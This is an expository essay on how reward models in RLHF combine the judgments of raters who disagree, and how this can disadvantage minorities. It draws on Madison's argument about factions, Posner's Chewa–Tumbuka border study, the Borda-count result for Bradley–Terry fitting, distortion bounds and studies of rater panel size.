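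Studies of single places also disagree, partly because they count different things. Lewis cites research finding that racial and ethnic minorities in California were no more likely than white voters to be on the losing side of an initiative. But when Hajnal and Louch, in *Are There Winners and Losers*, looked separately at initiatives about race and ethnicity, such as those on undocumented immigrants, affirmative action and bilingual education, they found that Latinos and Asian Americans were considerably less likely to win than white voters. Dyck and Lascher found 15 California initiatives between 1946 and 2016 that aimed to restrict the rights of racial, linguistic, sexual or ideological minorities, and one that aimed to expand civil rights.

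Both findings about California's minorities can be true at once. Suppose a group is on the winning side of 57 of 95 ordinary measures (60%) but only one of the five aimed at it. Its overall record is 58 of 100, close to its record on ordinary measures, even though it lost four of the five votes that mattered most to its rights. An average over pairwise comparisons can hide a minority's losses in the same way, because most comparisons have nothing to do with any particular group.

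Donovan (2013), in *Direct Democracy and Campaigns Against Minorities*, gives a reason why votes on single questions may be especially hard on minorities. Voters choosing a candidate weigh parties, records and many issues together. Voters deciding a ballot measure about a minority's rights judge one issue, and many will decide by whether they like the group. Lewis adds that legislators work with one another repeatedly, so those who ignore a minority's representatives may lose their votes later. Pairwise comparisons are more like ballot measures in this respect. A rater choosing between two answers about a religion judges only that subject and does not need its followers' support on anything else.

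Campaigns may create the shared motive that Madison hoped variety would prevent. In *Citizens as Legislators*, Wenzel, Donovan and Bowler used a survey of the same Americans in 1992 and 1994, when Californians voted to deny public services to illegal immigrants and their children. Respondents rated their feelings towards illegal immigrants from 0 to 100. After allowing for earlier feelings, education and other factors, identifying as Republican went with ratings about 4 points lower nationally, and about another 20 points lower in California. But politically attentive Californians became warmer towards immigrants. They describe their results as mixed, and their simpler comparison included only 62 Californians, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

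Evidence from Switzerland, which holds far more national referendums than any other country, also suggests that public attitudes matter. One study that Lewis cites found that comparatively few measures restricting minorities had passed there. Vatter and Danaci (2010), in *Majority tyranny due to popular votes?*, concluded that the effect of direct democracy on a minority depends strongly on how well integrated the minority is and whether voters see it as an out-group. They found that direct democracy in itself neither harms nor protects minorities.

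### The same two peoples on both sides of a border

States and countries differ in many ways besides size, which weakens comparisons between them. *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference* (Posner 2004) examines a case in which much else is held constant. In 1891 the British South Africa Company drew a boundary for administrative convenience that divided two peoples, the Chewas and the Tumbukas, between what are now Zambia and Malawi. Chewas are about 28% of the population in Malawi and about 7% in Zambia. Tumbukas are about 12% in Malawi and about 4% in Zambia.

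In 2001 Posner's team interviewed 180 people in four villages, one Chewa and one Tumbuka on each side of the border between Zambia and Malawi. The two villages of each people were less than 15 kilometres apart, grew similar crops, and were equally far from a paved road and from the nearest village of the other people. The researchers first asked what makes Chewas and Tumbukas different. People on both sides of the border mentioned the same things, such as language, dances and brideprice (seven cows for a Tumbuka bride and one chicken for a Chewa). Those who named any difference named an average of 1.66 in Zambia and 1.70 in Malawi.

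Although they described the same differences, they attached very different importance to them.

| Answer | Zambia | Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| People here would not vote for a presidential candidate from the other group | 21% | 61% |
| I would not vote for such a candidate | 24% | 45% |
| I would not marry someone from the other group | 24% | 55% |
| People here frown on such marriages | 6% | 38% |

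The differences remained when Posner controlled for respondents' group, sex, age and the number of cultural differences they had named. Posner attributes them to politicians, who look for groups large enough to be useful in a contest for national power. Chewas and Tumbukas are each large enough in Malawi, where politicians set them against each other, but too small in Zambia to be worth mobilising alone. When President Kenneth Kaunda appealed to ethnic loyalty in Zambia's 1991 election, he addressed both peoples together as "Easterners", who make up just over 20% of the country. He won 75% of the vote in two mainly Chewa districts and 81% in two mainly Tumbuka ones, but only 16% outside Eastern Province. In Malawi's 1994 election, Chewas and Tumbukas supported rival parties, and almost no one in either group voted for the other's party.

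Posner considered several other explanations. Both countries were British colonies with the same electoral rules, and similar missionary societies had left Tumbukas with about twice as much schooling as Chewas on both sides of the border. The most serious alternative is leadership. Hastings Banda, who ruled Malawi for thirty years, promoted Chewa culture and discriminated against other groups, Tumbukas in particular, while Kaunda preached national unity. Posner replies that this may explain why ethnicity mattered more in Malawi, but not why Banda picked that particular division. The reply is more persuasive about where the dividing line fell than about how deep the hostility went, since three decades of discrimination could embitter people whatever the size of their group.

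The comparison is useful for Madison's question because the two countries had almost the same number of people, about ten million each at their censuses of 1998 and 2000, so total population cannot explain the difference. Zambia has nearly eight times as much land, but Posner explains the difference by each group's share of the arena in which politicians compete, not by distance.

The study also shows a limit to what reducing a group's share of the population can do. In an earlier survey of 71 Chewas and Tumbukas in Zambia's Eastern Province, 92% trusted people from their own tribe and 87% trusted fellow Easterners, but only 61% trusted people from elsewhere in the country. The larger arena had moved the division from tribe to region without removing it. The Chewas also did not need to be a majority in Malawi to dominate it. Banda began with a group of perhaps 28%, added others by telling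 them they were really Chewas, and governed for most of that time without the competitive elections that Madison relied on to defeat a minority faction.

### Total size, number of groups and share

Around 2001, the economist Paul Collier compared countries where one ethnic group is a majority with countries divided among many small groups. He found that dominance by one group raised the risk of civil war and that having many small groups lowered it. This agrees with Madison, but civil war is a poor measure of how a minority fares, because a secure majority can oppress people too weak to fight back. Counting groups is also difficult. Posner points out that a standard list of African ethnic groups counts Chewas and Tumbukas separately in both Malawi and Zambia, although they are political rivals only in Malawi.

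Total size has the weakest support of the three candidates. The American republic grew eightfold while slavery expanded, large states banned same-sex marriage as readily as small ones, and two countries of equal population treated the same division quite differently. The number of groups matters mainly because having more groups can reduce the largest group's share. Minorities have less protection in a country with ten groups, one with 55% of the votes, than in a country with three equal groups that disagree with one another.

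A group's share of the arena fits the evidence best, but the share that matters is usually that of the minority's opponents. Gay voters were a small part of the electorate in every American state, both when the marriage bans passed and when opinion later turned in their favour. Over that time, the share of other voters who opposed them fell. The share opposed to a minority can also differ from one issue to the next. In an expert affidavit from the ACLU (2011), an American civil liberties organisation, a witness describes Madison as expecting the majority on one issue to dissolve and a different one to form on the next. Such shifts give little protection to a minority that faces the same majority on every question about its rights, even if it often wins on roads or taxes.

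The share that matters is the share of votes counted. Black people were once a majority in Mississippi, but their numbers did not protect them after most were kept from voting. For a rater pool, the nearest equivalent is the fraction of judgments on a given subject that come from people hostile to the group concerned.

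## How a reward model combines raters who disagree

How much harm hostile judgments cause depends on how the training procedure combines them with other raters' judgments. A legislature uses a simple rule, in which the side with more than half the votes wins. A reward model has to give each response a single score, and when raters disagree, no set of scores can match all their choices. The fitting procedure still produces scores, and in doing so it applies a voting rule, even if nobody at the company meant to choose one.

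### The Borda theorem

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied comparison data that leaves out something affecting people's choices, which they call hidden context. Hidden context may be a rater's income or religion, or a difference in how two raters read the same instructions. They proved that when a developer fits Bradley–Terry scores to such data, the scores rank responses by Borda count, which is a response's average win rate against the others. If raters choose a response over one of its two rivals 80% of the time and over the other 40% of the time, its Borda count is 0.60, and it will score higher than any response with a lower average.

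The proof compares two numbers for each response: its average win rate in the data, and the average win rate that the scores predict for it. If the first number is larger, raising the response's score improves the fit. If it is smaller, lowering the score does. At the best fit the two must therefore be equal for every response y:

average win rate of y in the data = average over all z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

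Here z runs over all the responses in the comparisons, comparing y with itself counts as a tie, and β is 1. The right-hand side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that treats AI training as a form of voting, traces the equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Zermelo assumed that each player had one true strength and that upsets were noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied his result to people who want different things. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved that DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model, also follows Borda count.

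### The college adviser

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find more helpful. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer answers about things other than the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users get slightly better answers, but low-income students lose advice they rely on to work out how to pay for college.

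Like the raters who mark down step-by-step answers, this majority means no harm. The outcome depends on how many people are on each side, because a comparison doesn't record how much each person cares. Suppose 80% of customers are high-income, as in an illustration by Siththaranjan and colleagues. Suppose also, with invented point values, that a paragraph about the grant makes an answer 1 point less useful to a high-income student and 10 points more useful to a low-income student. The average student gains (0.2 × 10) − (0.8 × 1) = 1.2 points, but the answer with the paragraph loses by 80 comparisons to 20. If each low-income student gained 1,000 points instead, the count would still be 80 to 20.

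Strength of feeling is also ignored when there are many responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count is equivalent to averaging each response's position in each person's ranking. They also prove that if a developer has only anonymous comparisons, even an unlimited number of them, no fixed method can always identify the responses with the highest average utility (how much a response is worth to a person).

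They don't treat this as purely a defect, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous. They also find that the scores rank responses correctly by average utility if hidden context acts like random noise of the same kind for every response. Lapses of attention may behave like that, but hostility to a religion does not, because it affects only the responses that concern that religion.

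Comparisons do carry some information about strength of feeling, because people who barely care choose almost at random. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two responses. In it, 90% of the population slightly prefer the second response, valuing it at 1 and the first at 0.5. The other 10% find the second offensive and value it at −10, against 0.5 for the first. If everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the majority pick the second only 62% of the time and the minority almost never do, so it wins 56% of comparisons, although its average utility is −0.1 and the first's is 0.5. If the minority valued it at −1,000, it would still win 56%, because they were already rejecting it nearly every time.

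### Why this is not simply majority rule

Borda count and majority rule agree when there are only two responses, but they can differ when there are three or more. Suppose 55% of raters rank A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A. Suppose also that raters compare every pair equally often and always choose the response they rank higher.

| Comparison | Share of raters who choose the first | Share that the fitted scores predict |
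|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A has an average win rate of 0.55 and B has (0.45 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.725, so B gets the highest score even though a majority prefer A to both of its rivals. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.53 above A, and A about 0.99 above C. They predict the wrong winner between A and B because B wins every comparison with C, which raises B's score.

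*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) makes the same point with a smaller group. In its example, three of five people like blue best, but red wins by 7 points to 6 because nobody ranks it last.

In the 55/45 example, everyone ranks B first or second, while 45% rank A last. According to Halpern and colleagues, Borda count favours responses that many people find acceptable over those with narrower but stronger support. A large minority can therefore block a response it strongly dislikes, even if a majority likes that response best, but it can't block a majority in a legislature this way.

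Critics complain that the rule rewards blandness. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equal groups judging summaries of a text. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary has the highest Borda count but the lowest average utility. It beats each of the others in only 50.3% of comparisons, but a wrong ranking, even by a small margin, is enough for training to push the system in the wrong direction.

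The protection also depends on which responses the raters see. In the 55/45 example, A beats B when C is left out. If A and B appear equally often, B wins only when C makes up more than 10% of the responses drawn for comparison. The raters' opinions are the same in every case. The result changes because the developer samples responses differently or the model that writes them produces a different mix. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Each paraphrase counts as a separate response in the comparisons, so an answer that nobody likes much can affect which of the others wins.

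Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each possible answer, then calculated Borda rankings while varying how often each answer appeared in comparisons. This variation could change the ranking in 306 questions, about 20%, and the top answer in 136. In half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking. Survey options are not chatbot responses, and dividing people into three political groups hides most of their differences. But the result suggests that the problem also occurs outside examples built to show it.

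### When the developer keeps only the majority's verdict

Some developers change the rule before they fit any scores. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects keep only the majority's verdict on each pair. This replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many of its head-to-head contests it wins by a majority. In the 55/45 example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first, reversing the result under Borda count.

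Recording only a panel's majority verdict also makes the number of raters on each pair important. Suppose 60% of a pool prefer A to B, and the developer draws each panel at random. A majority will choose A about 65% of the time in a panel of three and about 98% of the time in a panel of 101. The larger panel more reliably identifies what most of the pool prefers, but its verdict rarely reflects the preference of the other 40%.

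Theorists disagree about how often Borda count conflicts with majorities in practice. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that RLHF respects majority preferences under certain assumptions about what people prefer, which must rule out cases like the 55/45 example. Sometimes no ranking can respect every majority, because most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Such cycles become likely when there are many responses to rank, as there are for most prompts. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that they become almost certain as the pool of raters grows, but that cannot be true for a small set of responses. With three responses and people who rank them at random, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9%, however many people take part.

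### How closely real reward models follow the theorem

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response. A real reward model calculates all its scores from one set of parameters, so changing one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a linear reward model, which adds up fixed features of a response with adjustable weights, cannot reproduce Borda count. Halpern and colleagues show that one can construct cases in which every rater prefers one response but the fitted linear model scores the other higher. The unanimous comparison may depend on a feature that matters little elsewhere, while the fit favours features that explain most of the other comparisons. Later work found the same failure in more flexible models. These proofs show that the failure is possible, but they do not show that it is common.

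Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the data given to the models did not show which standard a rater had used. The models then scored pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into producing harmful material. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the model trained on both. This shows that combining two standards without labels can produce a model that meets neither reliably. The experiment does not measure Borda count directly, though in a small artificial test the learned scores followed it closely.

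They also trained a variant that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined. A developer could treat such a drop as a sign that raters are applying different standards. The sign is useful but imprecise, because Shirali and colleagues later proved that standard estimation methods cannot reliably measure the amount of such disagreement from anonymous comparisons.

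### How training can turn 60% into 98%

The reward model's scores do not yet determine how often the finished system gives each response. The last step of training maximises the average score minus λ times the distance from the starting model. At the best possible result, moving a little probability from one response to another brings no gain. This means that

score − λ × ln(final probability / starting probability)

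must be the same for every response. Rearranged, the condition says that

final probability is proportional to starting probability × e^(score / λ)

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, and the starting model gives each answer half the time. The gap between the fitted scores is ln(60/40), or about 0.405. The final odds of A over B are then e^(0.405/λ), or 1.5^(1/λ).

| λ | Odds of A over B | Share of answers that are A | Share that are B |
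|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% | 2% |

At λ = 1 the system splits its answers in the same proportions as the raters. At λ = 0.1 the minority's preferred answer almost disappears, even though the ratings are the same. More raters would not help, because the calculation already assumes 60% is the true figure. For the college adviser, whose customers are split 80 to 20, the odds against mentioning the grant at λ = 0.1 are 4^10, or about a million to one.

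The starting model can soften or strengthen this effect, but it has less influence when the penalty λ is weaker. If the starting model gave B 80% of the time, the trained system would give A only 27% of the time at λ = 1, but 94% at λ = 0.1.

Training amplifies the response with the highest score, even if most raters prefer another. In the 55/45 example, if the starting model gives A and B equally often and λ = 0.1, the trained model gives B more than 99% of the time, although 55% of raters prefer A. The formula describes the ideal end point of training, which real systems may not reach, but it explains why a modest difference in ratings can become a very large difference in behaviour.

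### How much average welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a ratio that they call distortion:

distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility that the method achieves

Distortion measures how much average utility is lost in the worst case over all possible populations. Every response has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person, and each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model based on their own utilities. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that people get half the average utility they could have had. When training penalizes moving away from the starting model, the comparison is with the best system that stays equally close to that model.

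Their main bounds apply as the number of comparisons goes to infinity, so any remaining loss comes from the method or from the kind of information it uses. A company with a billion raters would face the same bounds as one with a million.

Without the starting-model penalty, RLHF always gives the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most

((β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)))²

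which grows roughly as β². In the worst case it is at least about β when β is large. As an illustration, they suppose that a person choosing between a response worth 0 to them and one worth 1 picks the wrong one 1% of the time. That makes β about 4.6 and the upper bound about 5.5. RLHF would then always deliver at least 18% of the best possible average utility. This is a weak guarantee, but it is a worst case, and most populations should do better.

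The penalty makes the worst case far worse, because distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The proof uses three responses. Most people love C, mildly like A and see no value in B, while a tiny minority wants only B. Raters see C in nearly every comparison, so the scores of A and B depend almost entirely on how they do against C. Both usually lose, but B wins slightly more often because the minority strongly prefers it. The starting model almost never writes C, and the penalty keeps the trained system from learning to do so. That leaves A and B, and training favors B because its score is higher, although A would give far more utility on average. The result suits a tiny minority rather than nearly everyone else, so high distortion does not always mean that a majority has oppressed a minority.

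Gölz and colleagues also show that distortion has no limit if the developer chooses the two responses in each pair in a correlated way instead of independently.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) makes the exponential result look less alarming by showing that it comes from a mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the starting model tends to write. When the two match, a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores has a distortion that grows only in proportion to β, the best rate any method can achieve on such data. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. A developer can keep the mismatch small by having the starting model write the responses for comparison. Reusing comparisons from older models is likely to increase it.

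*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2026 conference paper, proves that the Borda count voting rule still violates important standards of fair voting when developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

A method with low distortion can also seriously harm a small group. If a response worth 1 to everybody was available, but 98% of users got a response worth 1 to them and the other 2% got one worth 0, the distortion is only about 1.02. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient for serving a varied population well.

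### What one comparison per person cannot reveal

Gölz and colleagues also prove that if each user supplies only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)). At β = 4.6 this is about 2.34. Nash learning from human feedback, a different way of training on comparisons, reaches this lower limit.

The proof describes a population that splits evenly on every pair of responses. Suppose there are a hundred responses and β is 4.6. About 19% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining 81% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. When users compare A with another response, the 19% choose A nearly every time, and the 81% choose it about 39% of the time because they only slightly prefer the other response. Together they choose A exactly half the time. When users compare two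 of the other responses, everyone is indifferent, so they also split evenly.

Response A has an average utility of 0.187, which is 2.3 times the 0.081 of each of the other 99 responses. But every pair in the data is tied, so a developer couldn't identify A as the best response, even with another billion single comparisons.

Linking two answers from the same person would show the developer that people are divided over A. If each user compared A with two different rivals, A would win both comparisons about 31% of the time, rather than the 25% that coin flips would produce. The developer still could not tell whether a few people love A or a few people hate it, because both patterns would produce the same 31%. Settling that would take more answers from each person or further assumptions about people. Halpern and colleagues report that under some such assumptions, two comparisons per person are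 enough to work out the whole range of preferences in the population. They also mention that developers could learn more from each person by asking them to pick the best of three responses or by recording how long they take to choose.

Standard RLHF counts wins and losses but ignores these links between comparisons made by the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that the limit of 2.34 therefore still applies to RLHF even when each user supplies many comparisons. Hired raters usually judge many pairs, so a developer could often keep the links. This would be harder with feedback from users who click only once.

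Shirali and colleagues tested how much it helps to have extra information about raters. They simulated three equal groups that preferred long, short or medium-length text, and used their choices to train a language model with 8 billion parameters. With anonymous comparisons, the reward model agreed with the groups' true average preference in 89.6% of test cases. They then resampled the three groups' choices on each pair until all three matched, and trained on that shared choice. This raised agreement to 93.9%. With direct preference optimization (DPO), agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. These gains are much smaller than the worst-case bounds might suggest. But the groups disagreed only about length, and the test measured how well the system served the average person, not how it treated the group that lost most.

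## More raters compared with more kinds of rater

A developer worried about its raters' prejudices can hire more raters, or raters who differ more from one another. The two often go together, since a pool of ten thousand usually includes kinds of people whom a pool of ten would miss. But they affect a minority differently, and Madison expected no benefit from numbers alone.

### What extra raters do to a 40% minority

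Suppose 60% of a population prefer response A and 40% prefer response B. A developer draws raters at random, shows them both responses and keeps only the majority's choice.

| Raters on the panel | Chance that B wins |
|---|---|
| 11 | 25% |
| 101 | 2% |
| 1,001 | less than one in a billion |

If most people prefer answer A to answer B, a panel of 11 raters can still choose B because six or more of its members happen to favor it. This becomes less likely as the panel grows, which helps when the question has a correct answer. But if most people enjoy A and a religious minority finds it insulting, adding raters only makes the minority more likely to be outvoted.

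A developer that records percentages instead of verdicts avoids this effect, but extra raters still only measure the 40% more accurately, without raising it. With 11 raters the observed share is typically off by about 15 percentage points, and with 1,001 by about 1.5. If the starting-model penalty is weak, the last step of training can turn an accurately measured 60% into 98%.

Small panels don't protect B's supporters either. B's supporters have a chance of winning each comparison, but over thousands of similar comparisons the panels of 11 still choose A three times out of four, and the reward model learns that A is better.

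### When a third group changes the result

Variety can do what headcount cannot. Suppose a user asks whether eating meat is wrong. Response A says that it is fine, B says that it is wrong, and C sets out the main arguments on each side. In one pool, 60% of raters rank A first, C second and B third, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In a more varied pool, 40% rank them A, C, B, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. If raters compare every pair equally often, the responses have these average win rates:

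| Response | Pool with two groups | Pool with three groups |
|---|---|---|
| A (eating meat is fine) | 60% | 52.5% |
| B (eating meat is wrong) | 40% | 35% |
| C (arguments on each side) | 50% | 62.5% |

A fitted reward model ranks responses by these averages, which are their Borda counts. In the first pool it ranks A first, and 40% of the raters get the response they like least. In the second it ranks C first, and no rater gets the response they like least. C would also win the second pool if the developer kept only majority verdicts, because it beats A by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35.

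The third group changes the winner because it reduces the largest group's share to less than half. If the three groups' shares are a, b and c, in the order above, A's average win rate is (1 + a − b) / 2 and C's is (1 + c) / 2. C is therefore ahead of A only if b + c is greater than a. Since the shares add up to 1, a must be less than one half. With three groups of 55%, 30% and 15%, A would win again, by 62.5% to 57.5%. This is very close to Madison's reasoning about interests and sects, in which a new group helps when it breaks up a majority and otherwise may change nothing.

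The starting model also has to write the compromise, C, at least some of the time. If it never does, raters can compare only A with B. The third group then has to choose between them, and A wins by 65 to 35.

Some choices have only two sides, however the developer collects responses. A system either answers a request or refuses it, so one side has a majority unless the raters tie. Suppose ten groups each make up a tenth of the pool, and a user asks for help with a sermon for an unpopular sect. If six of the groups prefer refusal, each for its own reasons, refusal wins by 60% to 40%, even though no group is larger than any other. Madison's hope that many sects would protect one another is less reassuring when the question is whether to tolerate one particular sect, because all the others can agree on the answer. A developer can sometimes give raters room to compromise by adding partial answers,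 or answers with a warning.

### A limit set by a group's share

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a limit on how well one reward model can fit a group whose preferences stand out from everyone else's:

distance ≥ ε × (1 − η) / (4 × D)

The distance is between the parameters of a reward model fitted to the whole pool and those of one fitted to the group alone. η is the group's share, ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are, and D caps the size of the features the model uses to calculate its scores. The number of raters does not appear because the result concerns what the model would learn from unlimited data. A second result extends the limit to the finished system.

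Suppose one group makes up 20% of the pool and chooses a certain response 90% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. The pooled rate is (0.2 × 90) + (0.8 × 30) = 42%, which is 48 points below the group's own rate. That gap is the 60-point difference between the group and everyone else, multiplied by 1 − 0.2, the share of the pool outside the group. If the group were half the pool, the pooled rate would be 60% and the gap 30 points. Hiring more raters in the same proportions helps the developer estimate the 42% more precisely but does not change the gap.

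Chakraborty and colleagues also ran a test in which GPT-4, then a leading language model, simulated two groups of raters with different preferences. They varied the ratio between the groups and measured how often a single reward model agreed with each group's choices. The last column shows the average agreement, calculated from their figures and weighted by group size.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy weighted by group size |
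|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.689 |

A coin toss would score 0.5, so at 10:1 the reward model was wrong about the minority's preferences more often than it was right. About three-quarters of the fall in accuracy came between 1:1 and 2:1, when the group went from half the pool to a third of it. The weighted average is almost the same at 10:1 as at 1:1, so a developer that tested its reward model on a random sample of its own raters would see hardly any sign that the model had become less accurate for the minority.

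The trained systems showed a similar pattern. The minority's simulated judge preferred the trained system to the untrained one in 52% of comparisons at 1:1 and in 45% at 10:1. The test used only 50 prompts, so a few points either way mean little. The experiments are also two years old and used a small model, with a language model in place of human judges. They illustrate the formula but don't show how large the effect is in a commercial system.

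In another of their experiments, the minority lost even though the two groups hardly disagreed. The system wrote film reviews for simulated raters, 80% of whom wanted positive reviews and cared little about length. The other 20% wanted short reviews and cared little about tone. Short, positive reviews would have pleased everybody, and the researchers produced some with a different training method, but ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority.

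Even when groups of raters are the same size, a reward model may fit some better than others. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated three groups of 20 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model matched the preferences of the best-fitted group 56.2% of the time and those of the worst-fitted group 40.3% of the time. This is weak evidence, because the reward model was very simple and did worse than a coin toss overall, and the researchers describe one of the three equal groups as the majority. Still, a single score has to rank the groups' favourite responses, so it can easily suit one group better than another of the same size.

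### Large pools, small panels

A pool of raters can be large even though only a few of them see any one item. In PRISM, participants rated answers in their own conversations, so each conversation had one rater. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) examines a dataset in which 1,481 people judged whether texts were positive or negative. They made 59,240 judgments on 14,071 texts, or about four per text. Three newer collections described in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) typically have four, five and eleven raters per item.

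If a group makes up 5% of a pool and three raters judge each item, the chance that at least one of them belongs to the group is about 14%, and the chance that two or more do is less than 1%. Those figures are the same whether the pool has a thousand members or a million. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue that diverse recruitment is not enough, partly because so few people rate each item that it may never reach someone with the relevant background. They add that crowdsourcing platforms often let people do as much work as they like, so the most prolific raters can dominate a dataset. In one hate-speech dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues examined, 18 people supplied more than 86,000 judgments.

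Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how often each rater agreed with the majority's labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. About a third of the raters in the pool of 1,481 had very low agreement. In a separate pool of 82 people who labelled emotions, about a third had very low agreement with the majority on disgust. The tasks differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pool size, but the fraction with very low agreement was no smaller in the larger pool. Average agreement in the larger pool was 0.42 for White raters and 0.37 for Black raters. That difference is statistically significant but small compared with the spread within each group, so race does not identify most of the people whom the majority overruled.

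Small panels also hide the reasons for a disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. In the test set, raters split only between "hateful" and "offensive" on 42.6% of the disputed posts.

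A 2–1 split can mean that raters apply different standards, or that one tired rater misread the post. Muhumuza and colleagues could partly check which, because HateXplain's raters had highlighted the words behind their verdicts. In 58.2% of the pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, the highlighted words overlapped by more than half. Many of these raters had evidently noticed the same words and judged them differently. The dataset has no information about the raters' backgrounds, so it cannot show whether the outvoted raters belonged to the groups the posts attacked.

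Muhumuza and colleagues trained three classifiers on the dataset. One learned from majority labels, one learned from the proportions of raters who chose each label, and one predicted individual raters' labels and averaged them. All three matched the majority label on about 70% of disputed posts. The second and third were less confident when they got a hateful-or-offensive case wrong, but not significantly more accurate on those cases. A classifier that must output one label will usually output the most likely one, even if it has learned that a third of people disagree. None of the three was a reward model, and Muhumuza and colleagues present the link to RLHF as a hypothesis.

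Some of the classifiers' apparent errors may be correct predictions of what most people think. If 60% of people would call a post offensive and 40% hateful, the majority of three random raters will choose "hateful" about 35% of the time. A classifier that always predicted the view of most people would then match the label in only 65% of such cases. The classifier trained on majority labels matched the label on 58% of disputed posts, compared with 80% of undisputed ones, and part of that gap probably comes from chance in which raters were on the panel.

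The number of raters needed depends on what the developer wants to know. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that about 20 raters per item give a reasonably reliable estimate of how polarised groups are, with little improvement after that. With 20 raters, a developer can tell a 12–8 split from a single dissenter, which isn't possible with three. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports higher numbers for comparing AI systems reproducibly. Once the analysis allowed for raters' habits, such as being consistently strict, the best number per item rose from 9 to 20 for one dataset and from 40 to 100 for another.

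Large panels are useful for finding out that a minority disagrees. But a developer that pays for 100 raters and records only the winner gets the 2% result in the first table.

### What changes when the pool's composition changes

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested the size and composition of rater panels separately. Their 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, talked to 21 language models and rated the answers. The dataset includes samples roughly matched to the census in Britain and the United States. The researchers repeatedly drew panels from the American sample and identified the model each panel rated highest on average. They then measured how well that model suited other people in the sample. Some panels were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Others were made up of 100 people who were all men, all white, or all aged 45 and over.

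Larger random panels chose better models for the sample as a whole, because small ones sometimes picked a poor model by chance. Panels drawn from one group tended to choose worse models for everyone outside it. Panels of 100 white people chose better models for the sample as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but worse ones for non-white people. One likely reason for the better overall result is that most of the sample was white, so an all-white panel measured the majority's taste with less noise. A developer that looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white panel.

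No model suited most people. Participants chose the best model's answer at most 45% of the time when they saw it beside answers from three others. Tastes also varied by region. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. The experiment is limited because all participants spoke English, the sample leaned white, Western and educated, and the panels chose among finished models from 2023 instead of training a new one.

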